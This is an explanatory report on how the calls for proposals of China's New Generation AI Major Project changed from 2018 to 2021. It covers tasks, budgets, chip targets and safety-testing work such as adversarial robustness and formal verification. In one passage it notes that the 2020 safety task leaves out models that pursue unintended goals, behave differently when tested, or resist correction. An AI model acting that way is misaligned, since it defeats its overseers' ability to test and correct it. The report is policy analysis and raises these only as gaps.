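# How the Calls for Proposals of China's New Generation AI Major Project Changed After 2018

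## The programme and its first call in 2018

The "New Generation Artificial Intelligence" Major Project is a research funding programme of China's Ministry of Science and Technology (科技部). English-language writers often call it the AI "Megaproject". It belongs to Science and Technology Innovation 2030, a group of large state projects with a horizon of 2030, and it pays universities, institutes and companies to work on AI problems that the ministry selects and announces through calls for proposals. Each call comes with a short guideline that lists the research tasks, the expected results and the funding available. The first call came out in October 2018, and further ones followed in 2020, 2021 and 2022.

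### Where the programme comes from

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published *A Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. To pay for the research, the State Council adopted a formula it called "1+N". The "1" is the Major Project, which covers basic theory and technologies that many applications share. The "N" stands for AI work within existing programmes with other purposes, including the National Natural Science Foundation, which funds mostly basic research, and the National Key R&D Programmes, which fund more applied work.

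The "N" also includes the other projects under Innovation 2030, among them the brain science project, which is easy to confuse with the Major Project. The State Council listed brain science and brain computing as a separate field with its own breakthroughs to make, which AI research should support. The Major Project has also funded brain-inspired computing, meaning models or hardware based on the structure or signalling of biological brains. Such tasks in an AI call belong to the Major Project's budget and provide no information about the brain science project's budget.

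According to *China's '1+N' funding strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a study by the consultancy DEVELOPMENT Solutions for the European Commission, the ministry is responsible for the whole "1+N" scheme through a council of 31 government agencies. The ministry published a draft of the first call for comment on 5 September 2018 and the final text on 12 October, according to the same study.

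### How a call works

Each guideline is divided into directions, such as basic theory or chips, and each direction into numbered tasks (1.1, 1.2 and so on). The ministry may fund one or more competing projects for each task. A team has to cover all the research content listed under its task. In the 2018 call, a project ran for three to five years and could have at most five sub-projects and ten participating institutions.

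Assessment targets are the measurable results the ministry later uses to judge a project. A guideline may set them in advance, for example as a minimum number of neurons, or leave them to the applicants, as the ministry mostly did in 2018.

Matching funds are money that applicants must bring from other sources, set as a minimum ratio to the central government's grant. In 2018 the ratio for chip projects was 2:1, so a team granted 20 million yuan would need at least 40 million more, for a total budget of at least 60 million. For key-technology projects the ratio was 1:1, so the same grant would require at least another 20 million, for a total of at least 40 million. The ratio affects who can apply, because a university group without backing from a company or local government will struggle to find two yuan for every yuan granted.

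The application itself has two stages, which the ministry's covering notice for the 2021 call describes in detail:

- Teams submit a pre-application of about 3,000 characters, with detailed goals and targets and a brief account of the technical approach. The deadline falls at least 50 days after the guideline appears. A recommending body, such as a provincial science department or a central ministry, has to vouch for the proposal.
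- An agency that manages projects for the ministry organises a first review, without interviews, and keeps three to four times as many proposals as it means to fund.
- The surviving teams write a full application, for which the agency allows 30 days. The project leader then defends it before a panel of experts by video.

Two further rules in the 2021 notice affect how calls can be compared. If a task attracts no more teams than the number of projects planned, the agency stops the selection for that task, and the ministry reconsiders the task for a later guideline. Where a guideline offers "one to two" projects, the ministry normally funds one. It funds a second only if the two best proposals score close together and take clearly different technical routes. The tasks listed in a guideline are therefore stronger evidence of what the ministry wanted than of what it funded.

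These rules date from 2021, but a ministry notice from late 2018 for the National Key R&D Programmes has the same two stages, including the 3,000 characters and the 50 days. The Major Project's first call therefore very probably worked in much the same way.

### What the ministry asked for in 2018

The ministry's 2018 guideline, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南*, is the baseline for later calls. It lists three directions and sixteen tasks, with 870 million yuan in central government funding.

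| Direction | Tasks | Projects per task | Maximum projects | Minimum matching funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | 7 | up to 3 | 21 | none set |
| Key common technologies | 7 | up to 2 | 14 | 1:1 |
| New sensing and smart chips | 2 | 1 to 2 | 4 | 2:1 |

The call allowed at most 39 projects, an average of about 22 million yuan each if the ministry had funded that many. The guideline sets no budget for individual tasks or directions.

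In the first basic theory task (1.1), the ministry wanted new neural network models that borrow from the mechanisms of biological cognition, learn from few or unlabelled examples, reorganise their own structure and produce results that people can understand. Task 1.2 concerns perception that keeps working when the surroundings change, since the ministry says performance drops sharply when a system moves to a new setting. Task 1.3 is about causal inference across text, images and other media with the help of common-sense knowledge, and 1.4 is about decisions in games where the players lack full information. The remaining three cover how useful collective behaviour emerges from large crowds (1.5), how to keep a human in the loop of an AI system (1.6), and how to coordinate people, machines and materials in a factory (1.7).

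The key technology tasks are closer to products. Task 2.1 is an engine that extracts knowledge from data and uses it to answer questions, and 2.2 is a system that reasons over a knowledge graph, a store of facts linked by their relations. The next three tasks cover active seeing and hearing in complex scenes (2.3), steering group behaviour (2.4), and hardware and software for people and machines that work together (2.5). The last two are in robotics, one for unmanned platforms at sea, on land, in the air and in space (2.6), and the other for robots that learn delicate work such as precision assembly (2.7).

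The remaining tasks concern chips. Task 3.1 is for sensors and chips modelled on sight, hearing, touch and smell, with functions like those of living things and better performance. Task 3.2 is for an instruction set for neural network processors, the list of elementary commands that a chip can execute. The ministry wanted it to support both training and running networks, and wanted a platform standard that did not depend on any particular chip's internal design. If several makers adopt one instruction set, software written for one maker's chip can run on another's. The winning team also had to build a chip to show that the standard works.

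Only two of the sixteen tasks contain any numbers. In 2.1, the engine must prove itself in one or two knowledge-intensive fields and answer questions at least as well as the average expert or practitioner. In 2.2, the knowledge graph must reach a scale of a billion or more, though the guideline does not specify a billion of what. The chip tasks give no figures for speed or power consumption, which came with the 2021 call. For the key technologies, the ministry told applicants to propose their own testable performance figures and said it would weigh these heavily in choosing winners. By contrast, the first task in the draft of the 2020 call, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, requires a model on the scale of at least a million neurons.

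Several themes of the later calls already appear in loose form in the 2018 call: networks and sensors that imitate biology, the common instruction set, and open source. The ministry encouraged theory teams to open their code and share their data, and encouraged open source for the key technologies, but did not make it a condition for either.

Task 1.6 of the 2018 text also mentions loss of control. The ministry wanted human judgement coupled closely with machine intelligence to avoid "decision risks and loss of system control" (决策风险和系统失控). It attributed these risks to the limitations of AI technology, so its concern was a system that fails because it is not good enough, under conditions its designers did not foresee. The task does not cover capable systems that resist their operators.

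The first call has no separate tasks for several topics in the State Council's 2017 plan. These include brain-inspired computing and quantum computing for AI, which were among the plan's eight areas of basic theory, and natural language processing, which was one of its eight key technologies. The State Council also wanted tools to evaluate the security of AI algorithms and platforms, but no task in the first call covers them, and the ministry did not turn to safety testing until 2020. The call also has no direction for applications, although the guideline names them as one of four levels on which the Major Project should work.

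### From the draft to the final text

The draft for comment, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南征求意见稿*, is similar to the final guideline, but it has seventeen tasks, no budget and no matching ratios, and all projects were to end by 2020.

The final text dropped one task, 3.3, which would have funded an open-source AI platform and a prototype of an "intelligent operating system" that supported many kinds of hardware and provided shared libraries of algorithms and models. The final text added a general encouragement of open source, but this is much weaker than a funded project because applicants can ignore it. The draft allowed one or two projects per basic theory task and the final text allowed up to three, which raised the maximum for basic theory from 14 projects to 21.

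The change that matters for AI safety is in task 1.1. The final text, which came five weeks after the draft, adds 神经网络对抗和安全性 to the topics for new neural network research. The phrase refers to adversarial attacks on neural networks and to their *anquan*. An adversarial attack is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets it wrong. *Anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security" in Chinese, and next to adversarial attacks "security" is probably the better translation, or robustness against hostile inputs. (The same word appears in task 2.6 of both versions, where it plainly means that unmanned systems should interact safely.) The addition is one of about seven topics in the list and has no target of its own, and a team could have satisfied it with a modest part of its work.

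Other edits made the call vaguer or less sensitive. Task 2.2 lost its requirement that the system be more accurate than a mid-level expert, and its purpose changed from the supervision (监管) of media content to its management (管理). The draft of task 2.4 was about crowds of programmers who build software together, with a target of a community on the scale of a million. The final version is about group behaviour in general and includes real-time reasoning and adversarial techniques. In two theory tasks, 1.2 and 1.4, the ministry removed the word for "general" or "general-purpose" (通用) from its description of the intelligence it wanted. Neither document contains a reason for these changes. The removal of "general" is only weak evidence of a retreat from general AI, because task 2.2 kept its aim of moving from directed to "general" reasoning.

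### How large the programme was

In *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D*, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, tried to fit the 870 million yuan into a wider estimate of Chinese spending. They wanted a figure fairly comparable with US federal spending on non-defence AI research, so they applied the US budget definition to the Chinese tasks. Under that definition, a task counts as AI only if no neighbouring category, such as robotics or human-computer interaction, fits it better. Ten of the sixteen tasks qualified. The other six were the two robotics tasks, the two on people working with machines, the one on new sensors and the factory task. Their AI total therefore excludes Task 1.6, which raises the concern about loss of control.

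The guideline has no budget per task, so the paper divides the money evenly, at about 54 million yuan per task. Ten tasks come to 540 million yuan, or $82 million. Adding $32 million from the National Natural Science Foundation and $24 million from the National Key R&D Programmes gives the paper's headline figure of $138 million for 2018.

That figure is a lower bound for three channels of central, civilian funding. It excludes matching funds, defence research, the AI content of projects whose main subject is something else, and the guidance funds through which Chinese governments invest in companies. The even split is a weak assumption, but it may not distort the estimate much. Dividing the money by the maximum number of projects instead gives the ten tasks about 558 million yuan. Timing is a bigger problem. Colvin and colleagues assumed that the 870 million yuan covers the full life of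 the projects, so the $82 million comes to between $16 million and $27 million a year over three to five years. It is also a budgeted amount, because they found a list of the winners but not the sums awarded. Universities or government research institutes led all but two of the winning projects, which fits a call with more than half its places in basic theory.

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, Acharya and Arnold (2019) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a different method and reached a far higher number. They estimated, with low to moderate confidence, that all public spending on AI research in 2018, including military research, came to a few billion dollars. They took the Finance Ministry's totals for research and development, estimated AI's share from the Natural Science Foundation and the National Key R&D Programmes, and applied that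 share to the totals. They did not use the Major Project to estimate the share because public data on China's megaprojects was too patchy.

The two results differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because of extrapolation. Colvin and colleagues counted only the spending they could see and argued that the rest is too opaque for a credible national total. Acharya and Arnold assumed that the visible spending resembles the whole, and warned readers to rely only on the order of magnitude of their figures. Both positions seem defensible, and on either one the Major Project received little money. Acharya and Arnold convert its 870 million yuan to $126 million, which is a few per cent of a total of a few billion dollars, even before the money is spread over several years. The project nevertheless remained prominent. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review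 Commission*, still named it alongside the National Key R&D Programmes as a way for the state to channel money into AI research.

### What exists in English

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by specialists in Chinese technology policy, contains the whole 2017 plan in English. For the 2018 call, Colvin and colleagues give English names for all sixteen tasks, and DEVELOPMENT Solutions points to an entry in an EU-funded online database of Chinese funding calls. The names alone leave out much of what the tasks cover. For example, the task "A New Generation of Neural Network Models" includes adversarial attacks and *anquan*. The guidelines for 2020, 2021 and 2022 are available in Chinese, but it is unclear whether anyone has published a full English translation.

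## The 2020 call: brain-inspired models, safety testing and applications

### The gap in 2019

The ministry appears to have published no guideline for 2019, most likely because it thought the first call already covered that year. The 2018 draft for comment tied its projects to the Major Project's interim goals for 2020. The final text set longer project periods, but under either version the first projects would have been running throughout 2019.

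The ministry may also have assigned some work without an open call. In spring 2019 Zhang Guanglian, deputy head of Beijing's science and technology commission, said the city would seek the ministry's support to take on tasks under the Major Project, according to the news site 环球网 (Huanqiu). He could have meant direct assignment or only help with ordinary applications. The ministry did have a procedure for directed applications in the related National Key R&D Programmes, where a notice from 科技部 (2020) applies its minimum-competition rule only to "non-directed" tasks. There seems to be no public record of directed projects under the Major Project in 2019.

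Most of the ministry's visible activity that year was organising work that others paid for. On 1 August the ministry (MOST) set rules for company-run AI platforms, available in English as *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019). A leading company in a field such as speech recognition opens its test data, models and software to smaller firms and researchers, and bears most of the cost. In principle each field gets one platform. The platforms resemble the open-source platform that the ministry had cut from the 2018 call, except that the state no longer pays. Members of the Major Project's expert advisory group help judge the applications. Operators must follow national governance principles for "responsible" AI, and the ministry can close a platform on the broad ground that it has "a negative effect on society".

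By 31 October there were fifteen such platforms, vice-minister Li Meng said at a Beijing conference, according to 环球网's *2019北京智源大会在京开幕 中外学术大咖共话人工智能研究前沿* (2019). Li did not mention a second call when listing the ministry's other measures, which included a national AI governance committee and its principles, the launch of the Major Project, and pilot zones in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and Hefei, where local governments try out AI applications and policies.

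Local funding was large compared with the Major Project's. Zhang said that Beijing's commission gave one institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, 340 million yuan over 2018 and 2019. That is about 60 per cent of the ministry's budget for the whole 2020 call.

### Less money, more projects, smaller teams

The 2020 guideline has four directions and 22 tasks, with 560 million yuan in central funding.

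| Direction | Tasks | Projects per task | Maximum projects | Minimum matching funds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | 5 | up to 4 (up to 10 for task 1.5) | 26 | none set |
| Key common technologies | 11 | 1 to 2 | 22 | 2:1 |
| New sensing and smart chips | 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 | 1:1 |
| Applications for the economy and society | 5 | 1 to 2 | 10 | 2:1 |

The budget was more than a third smaller than in 2018, while the maximum number of projects rose from 39 to 60. Sixty projects would have received about 9 million yuan each on average, compared with 22 million in 2018. The ministry probably funded fewer than sixty, because it normally funds only one project where it offers "one to two". If it funded one project for each of the seventeen tasks outside basic theory, the maximum would be 43 and the average about 13 million yuan. When the ministry does fund two projects for the same task, it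 pays them in two phases and reviews both after the first phase to decide how to continue.

The 2020 call swapped the matching ratios for technologies and chips, so technology teams now had to bring twice as much outside money for the same grant, and chip teams half as much. The guideline gives no reason for the swap, but it makes commercial sense because the technology tasks had moved closer to saleable products and the only chip task was for an experimental design with no obvious market.

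The ministry wanted small teams for basic theory, so projects under tasks 1.1 to 1.4 could have at most two sub-projects and two institutions, compared with five and ten elsewhere. Task 1.5, on advanced machine learning, was for younger researchers, and its project leaders had to be born on or after 1 January 1980, making them about 40 at most. (The National Key R&D notice of March 2020 set the cut-off at 1960.) Unlike other applicants, these leaders could choose part of a long list of topics, from quantum machine learning to learning without labels, and propose their own targets.

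The other large change is the wider use of numerical assessment targets. Only two of the sixteen tasks in 2018 contained numbers. In 2020 every task has a paragraph of targets, and all seventeen tasks outside basic theory include numbers. For example, a system that marks school essays must reach a level of agreement with human markers that is at least 99 per cent of the level between human markers.

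### Brain-inspired models and a chip to run them

Three tasks draw directly on the brain. Task 1.1 covers neural networks modelled on particular brain circuits, with features such as memory and sparse coding, in which only a small share of the neurons respond strongly to any one input. The ministry said that existing networks need too many labelled examples, cope badly with change, are hard to explain and use too much energy, and it wanted to correct these faults. A winning team had to improve performance in noisy conditions by an order of magnitude and match previous performance with an order of magnitude less labelled data. The guideline does not name a baseline or a test for either target, so whether a team met them would depend largely on what it chose to compare itself with.

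Task 1.2 is for spiking neural networks. A unit in an ordinary network takes in numbers and passes on a number. A spiking neuron receives pulses over time and sends a pulse of its own only when enough have arrived close together. A common simple model tracks the neuron's voltage V:

τ · dV/dt = −V + R · I(t)

Here I(t) is the incoming current, R is the neuron's resistance, and τ sets how quickly the voltage V leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a pulse and V drops back to zero. The timing and frequency of these pulses carry the information. A neuron that receives no input does almost no computation, which is the source of the hoped-for energy savings.

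The ministry wanted one such network to perceive, learn and decide, and to be tested on drones or robots. In a typical design, the network first turns sensor readings into pulses, so that a brighter spot produces more pulses or earlier ones. It learns by changing the strength of its connections. One rule taken from biology strengthens a connection if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens it if the order is reversed. To decide, the network uses groups of output neurons that stand for different actions, and chooses the action whose group fires most.

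Networks of neurons that either fire or do not are hard to train, because the usual method calculates how a small change in each connection would alter the error, and these neurons do not respond smoothly to small changes. The ministry therefore wanted new supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning methods for patterns of pulses, along with a probabilistic theory for handling uncertain information from several senses. The model had to be biologically plausible and support at least five different learning, memory and decision tasks. The team also had to release its data, models and code.

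Task 3.1 is for a neuromorphic chip. A conventional computer moves data back and forth between memory and processor, which costs time and energy. The ministry wanted storage and processing in the same place, on a chip that combines different kinds of device. It had to learn while running and keep its settings when the power was off. The minimum figures were:

- more than 200,000 neurons and 20 million synapses (the connections between neurons), or about a hundred synapses per neuron
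- less than 50 nanoseconds to read or write a synapse
- more than a trillion pulse operations per watt (presumably per second)
- a larger test platform with over 4 million neurons and 30 trillion pulse operations per second, running at least two typical AI tasks

At the minimum sizes, the platform would need about twenty chips, which together would draw about 30 watts. This is close to the 25 watts that *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives for the human brain. But the brain has some 86 billion neurons, more than 20,000 times as many as the platform.

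The 2018 call had already sought networks that borrow from biological cognition and learn from few examples, and sensors modelled on the senses. Much of task 1.1 continues that work with firmer targets. Spiking networks and neuromorphic hardware had no task of their own in 2018, so tasks 1.2 and 3.1 are new. Hannas and colleagues distinguish "weak" brain-inspired AI, which imitates what the brain can do, from "strong", which imitates how neurons do it. In those terms, the ministry moved from mostly weak brain-inspired AI in 2018 to partly strong in 2020.

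### Was the brain the main line?

Hannas and Chang make a much larger claim in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*. They read the State Council's 2017 plan as containing a top-down programme to "merge" (混合) human and artificial intelligence through brain-inspired AI, brain mapping and brain-computer interfaces. They note that the plan uses the word "brain" 27 times and devotes two of its eight areas of basic theory to what they count as AI-brain research. They also point to new funding categories at the National Natural Science Foundation and to thirty institutes that focus mainly on this work. In a survey they cite, 74 per cent of Chinese AI scientists and 83 per cent of the specialists in brain-inspired work thought brain-inspired AI would lead to general AI. Hannas and Chang thought this improbable within five years, and recommended drawing Chinese scientists into an international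 safeguards regime.

The 2020 task list gives this reading only modest support. Three of the 22 tasks are clearly brain-inspired, and they account for at most ten of the sixty possible projects. The final guideline has no task on brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. A generous count could reach six tasks by adding task 1.3, on common sense and intuitive reasoning, and the two tasks on "hybrid" intelligence (2.3 and 2.10), since Hannas and Chang treat that part of the plan as AI-brain research. But task 2.3 is about a driver and a car sharing control of the steering, and task 2.10 is about online teaching with virtual tutors, so "merge" is a dramatic translation of 混合 ("hybrid") here.

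Their claim is about China as a whole, though, and the Major Project is only one budget. The separate brain science project and the Natural Science Foundation could provide most of the brain-related funding. Hannas and colleagues tried to work out the foundation's share but concluded that the available data did not allow it. The call therefore cannot refute the wider claim, but it shows that brain-inspired research was a minority interest within the state's main AI project. Li Meng's speech also fits badly with a drive towards general AI. According to 环球网, the vice-minister said strong AI was still rather distant and warned against fear based on the belief that it would arrive soon.

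### Testing and proving AI *anquan*

*Anquan* was one of several topics in a task on neural networks in 2018, but in 2020 it had its own task, 2.1, on theory and a verification platform for AI *anquan*. The task's research content combines several methods that give different kinds of assurance.

Formal verification tries to prove that a system meets a stated requirement for every input in a defined range. For an image classifier, the requirement might be that every image within a small distance of a given image gets the same label. Testing can check only some of those images. The ministry wanted such methods to establish whether a model behaves as designed, which states it can reach, and whether those states are safe.

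The ministry wanted automatic generation of test cases, with and without access to a model's internals, for systems too large or complicated for formal proofs. It named three techniques from software engineering. Differential testing feeds the same input to several systems and looks for disagreements. Mutation testing introduces deliberate faults to see whether the tests catch them. Dynamic symbolic execution follows one run of a program, records the conditions that determined its path, and solves for a new input that would take a different path.

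Certified robustness training produces a network with a proof that no change to its input below a certain size can alter its answer. This is stronger than ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked examples but may leave it vulnerable to new attacks. The ministry wanted research on both, and on checking software and hardware together in safety-critical systems.

The winning team had to formally verify at least three common types of deep learning model and one common development framework, at a scale of at least a million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Defence and performance tests had to work on much larger networks, with around 100 million parameters, in close to real time. The smaller version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, had 110 million parameters, so only the tests would reach models then in everyday use. The team also had to develop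 at least three automated attack and defence techniques, support three hardware environments, and build a platform on which attackers and defenders could play out different scenarios.

All of this concerns systems that fail to meet a requirement someone has already written down, whether or not an attacker causes the failure. The task does not cover how to write the requirement when people cannot fully specify what they want. It also leaves out misuse by a system's own operator and models that pursue unintended goals, behave differently when they detect a test, or resist correction. The 2018 phrase about "loss of system control" does not reappear. The nearest equivalent is in task 2.3, on shared driving, which requires the team to measure how quickly a car can reassign control and work out a fail-safe response for emergencies.

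### From methods to products

The 2018 call had no direction for applications. The 2020 call had five application tasks, two in manufacturing and three in medicine. The shift toward applications went beyond these five, because several of the "common technologies" were also products for one industry, such as tools for inspecting factory goods (2.5), detecting financial risk (2.7), marking homework (2.8) and running customer service (2.9).

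The medical assistant in task 4.3 is meant to relieve doctors of repetitive work and reduce errors in small local clinics. It directs patients to the right level of care, suggests diagnoses and treatments, helps with records and follows up after treatment. It uses a knowledge graph that includes causal links and is drawn from clinical data, guidelines and medical literature. The graph must cover over 90 per cent of clinical knowledge and reason with over 95 per cent accuracy, and the assistant must work at a "human-like" level in at least five departments. Trials must take place in at least five top-grade hospitals and ten local institutions. The number of trial sites is easy to check, but it is unclear how anyone would measure the share of clinical knowledge covered.

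Task 2.4 covers swarms of drones or other unmanned vehicles. A swarm must have at least 100 members of at least three kinds, let vehicles join or leave during a mission, and handle at least three complex scenarios. Its planning methods must not depend on the size of the group. It must also maintain situational awareness under strong interference and while its communication links change. The listed uses are disaster rescue, environmental monitoring, logistics and emergency response. The guideline mentions no military use, but resistance to interference would be as useful against military jamming as in a disaster area.

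Task 2.6 is for software that detects "social risk" and supports decisions about it. The software must combine information in more than 20 languages from 100,000 public sources, and build a knowledge graph with tens of millions of nodes and hundreds of millions of links. The team must develop at least 100 algorithmic models, and the system must analyse social networks with around ten billion connections and answer searches within minutes. It must then be used at scale in at least two fields of "major social risk" warning. The guideline never defines social risk, which could cover epidemics or financial panics, and equally protest and public opinion. The same tools would serve all of these, so a funded project's purpose would depend on which fields it chose.

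### What changed after the January draft

The January 2020 draft contains the same 22 topics as the final guideline but omits the budget, matching ratios and, for most tasks, limits on team size. It is probably genuine, since Beijing Institute of Technology and Northwest University both hosted copies. The words "first batch" appear in the draft's title but not in the final one, which may mean the ministry gave up plans for a second batch in 2020.

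The draft of task 1.1 required at least a million neurons, but the final text only requires a "large-scale" model. This did not necessarily make the task easier, because the number of artificial neurons is a poor measure of what a network can do, and the targets for noise and labelled data stayed. The ministry also removed the study of high-resolution recordings from across the cerebral cortex, the part closest to neuroscience. In task 1.2, it replaced a model of several cooperating brain regions with a network defined by its spiking neurons. It dropped a target on reversal learning, in which an animal or a model must unlearn a rule once the rewards switch, and added the requirement for five different tasks. Both edits moved the work away from copying the brain and towards useful performance.

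The *anquan* task was originally task 1.6, under basic theory. The ministry moved it to the common technologies, which brought it under the 2:1 matching-funds rule, a requirement that is hard for a university group to meet alone. The ministry also made the task more practical by adding the attack and defence platform, the development framework and a procedure for certifying AI systems.

Elsewhere, the final text often sets stricter tests but requires fewer sites. The swarm task requires three kinds of vehicle instead of two and adds three safety tests. The tumour imaging task (4.4) requires 3,000 cases for each disease instead of 3,000 in total, with laboratory pathology as the reference standard. The number of schools that had to use the marking system fell from 100 to 10, and the number of care homes and similar sites for service robots fell from 100 to 20.

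The ministry made two late additions concerning the people whose data the systems use. In task 4.5, on monitoring behaviour in hospitals, it added informed consent from patients, and in task 4.2, on industrial knowledge, it added research on preventing privacy violations and leaks. It added no such condition to the social-risk task.

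## The 2021 call: chips, software platforms and learning theory

The Ministry of Science and Technology's covering notice for the third call is dated 1 July 2021 and gave teams until 26 August to submit a pre-application. The guideline has four directions and 21 tasks, with 534 million yuan in central funding, slightly less than in 2020.

| Direction | Tasks | Projects per task | Maximum projects | Minimum matching funds |
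|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic theory | 3 | up to 4 | 12 | none set |
| Basic hardware and software | 8 | 1 to 2 | 16 | 2:1 |
| Applications for the economy and society | 7 | up to 2 (up to 4 for task 3.4) | 16 | 2:1 (4:1 for two farming tasks) |
| Applications for social governance | 3 | up to 2 | 6 | 2:1 |

The 2020 call had only one hardware task, the neuromorphic chip. In 2021, hardware and software together formed a separate direction with eight tasks, and the maximum number of theory projects fell from 26 to 12. The 2021 call no longer included the "key common technologies" direction, which had been the largest in 2020.

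Three of the eight tasks are for chips (2.1 to 2.3) and one is for an open controller that works in several kinds of unmanned vehicle (2.4). The other four are mostly for software. The platform in task 2.5 must train at least 1,000 agents at once by reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and reward. Task 2.7 is for a system that writes software together with people. It must generate code modules in at least three fields, with developers accepting more than 40 per cent of its output.

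### A chip for training large networks

Training a large network consists mostly of multiplying matrices, over and over, on many chips that constantly exchange results. A chip for this work therefore needs raw speed, fast links to its neighbours and tolerable power consumption. In task 2.1, 科技部 set a minimum for each. The natural comparison is the A100, a leading accelerator of the time, for which NVIDIA published these figures:

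| | Task 2.1 | A100 (80 GB PCIe card) |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | at least 800 teraflops | 312 teraflops |
| 8-bit integer arithmetic | at least 1,600 TOPS | 624 TOPS |
| 32-bit arithmetic | at least 400 teraflops | 156 (TF32) or 19.5 (full FP32) |
| Power | at most 300 watts | 300 watts |
| Link between chips | at least 500 GB/s | 600 GB/s |

A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second on numbers with a fractional part, while one TOPS is a trillion operations of any kind per second. At 16 bits, the ministry wanted about 2.6 times the A100's speed for the same power (800 / 312). The ratio is the same at 8 bits, and also at 32 bits if the ministry meant TF32, a shortened format that the guideline lists among those the chip must support. If it meant full 32-bit numbers, the chip would have to be twenty times as fast as the A100, which is hard to believe.

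The guideline does not specify how to count operations. NVIDIA also publishes "with sparsity" figures, which are twice as high and apply when the chip can skip zeros in a suitably pruned network. A team that counted this way could reach 800 teraflops with a chip only about 1.3 times as fast as the A100.

Even so, the target was high for a Chinese chip. A separate industry call, *2021年人工智能产业创新任务揭榜挂帅申报指南* (2021), set a goal of a training chip with 128 teraflops at 16 bits and a typical power of up to 400 watts by 2023. The ministry was asking for about eight times as much performance per watt. The industry call was for products that companies could sell at scale, so its figures are probably the better guide to what Chinese firms then expected to manufacture.

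Eight chips working together had to reach a "linearity" of at least 0.9, which means doing at least 7.2 times the work of one chip. This limited how much speed could be lost to chips waiting for each other. The system also had to scale to 128 nodes.

The chip's energy efficiency must be at least 100 times that of the latest combination of processors and graphics chips. This target looks inconsistent with the rest, since the peak figures imply an improvement of less than threefold. A 100-fold improvement is conceivable only for work in which a graphics chip spends most of its time waiting for data from memory. The ministry had such work in mind, since the chip must handle "embedding" lookups. In a recommendation system, for example, a huge table holds a list of numbers for every user and product, and each prediction needs only a few rows. The task does not mention language models.

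### Chips for sensors and autonomous machines

Task 2.2 is for a chip that senses, stores and computes in one package. Normally a converter turns the analogue signal from a camera's sensor into numbers before computing begins. The ministry wanted some of the computing done on the analogue signal and the rest inside the memory, which saves energy needed to move data.

One kind of memory in the task, RRAM, stores a value as the ease with which a cell conducts current. If G is a cell's conductance and V the voltage on its row, the current that leaves column j is

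I_j = Σ_i G_ij · V_i

The memory performs a neural network layer's multiplications and additions without moving the stored values. The chip had to process 30 frames a second, use at most one watt and recognise objects or predict collisions. At the minimum size of 2 megabytes, the memory would hold about two million 8-bit weights, enough only for a small network.

Task 2.3 called for a standard computing unit for autonomous machines, which processes sensor data as it streams in and sends less of it to a data centre. The ministry wanted a chip with a peak efficiency of 1,000 TOPS per watt, twenty times the figure in task 2.2 and a hundred times the minimum for small chips in task 2.8. At that efficiency, a chip running at the required 50 TOPS would draw only 0.05 watts. The guideline does not specify the numerical precision for this target. Very low precision might explain part of the gap,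 but the figure is still hard to accept as stated.

### From standards to scale

In its 2018 chip tasks, the ministry asked for sensors modelled on the senses and a common instruction set, but gave no performance figures. In 2020 it asked for an experimental neuromorphic chip and set targets for its number of neurons and synapses. In 2021 it set targets in operations per second and per watt, which buyers use to compare chips.

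The 2021 guideline kept some ideas from earlier calls. Task 2.2 covers sensors, as in 2018, and computing inside memory, as in 2020, but for conventional networks. Task 2.8 has the same aim as the 2018 instruction set, which was software not tied to one maker's chip. It requires a distributed learning system that runs on at least three kinds of domestic AI chip, with standard interfaces between hardware and software. The guideline does not mention spiking networks or neuromorphic hardware, but the ministry had not necessarily given up on them, since the 2020 projects ran for three to five years.

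Two further tasks, which the ministry filed under economic applications, concern electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design chips. A modern chip has too many parts to place by hand, so EDA tools turn a description of what a circuit should do into a layout that a factory can make, and check its timing and power use.

Task 3.1 is for analogue circuits, where engineers still do much of the layout by hand. The software must adapt an existing layout to a different manufacturing process, and the team must have at least three chips manufactured to prove it works. Task 3.2 is for digital circuits. Machine learning must predict where wiring will become congested, with at least 85 per cent accuracy on designs with about ten million cells, and improve a combined measure of power, performance and area by at least 10 per cent. Tests must cover several processes, from 32 nanometres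 down to 7. In both tasks the lead applicant must already be able to produce electronic design automation (EDA) products, which rules out most university groups as leaders.

### PaddlePaddle and MindSpore

Tasks 2.1, 2.6 and 2.8 all require support for at least four mainstream open-source frameworks, "including PaddlePaddle and MindSpore". A framework is the software programmers use to define and train a neural network. It breaks the network into basic operations and passes them to the chip. Each framework needs its own connection to each type of chip, so even a fast chip will have few users if it doesn't support popular frameworks.

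PaddlePaddle comes from the Chinese search company Baidu and MindSpore from Huawei. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from the German think tank MERICS, dates MindSpore's open-source release to March 2020 and links it to China's attempt to rely less on frameworks from Google and Meta. Most researchers used those frameworks, Google's TensorFlow and Meta's PyTorch.

The requirement does not exclude the American frameworks, because a team that must support at least four could support both these and the two Chinese ones. Guangdong province's AI call, *2020～2021年度广东省重点领域研发计划“新一代人工智能”重大专项申报指南*, lists exactly these four as examples of mainstream frameworks. The ministry guaranteed the two Chinese frameworks support on new hardware, which chip makers might not have provided on the basis of market share alone.

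### Did export controls cause the turn to domestic hardware?

Four tasks in the 2021 guideline contain the terms 国产 ("domestically made") or 自主可控 ("autonomous and controllable", the usual phrase for technology that foreigners cannot cut off), or both. Neither term appears in the 2018 or 2020 guideline. The unit for autonomous machines must use domestic chips, operating systems and frameworks, and the distributed learning system must run on domestic chips. The digital design task is meant to improve domestic EDA tools, and task 3.3 must produce "autonomous and controllable" industrial software.

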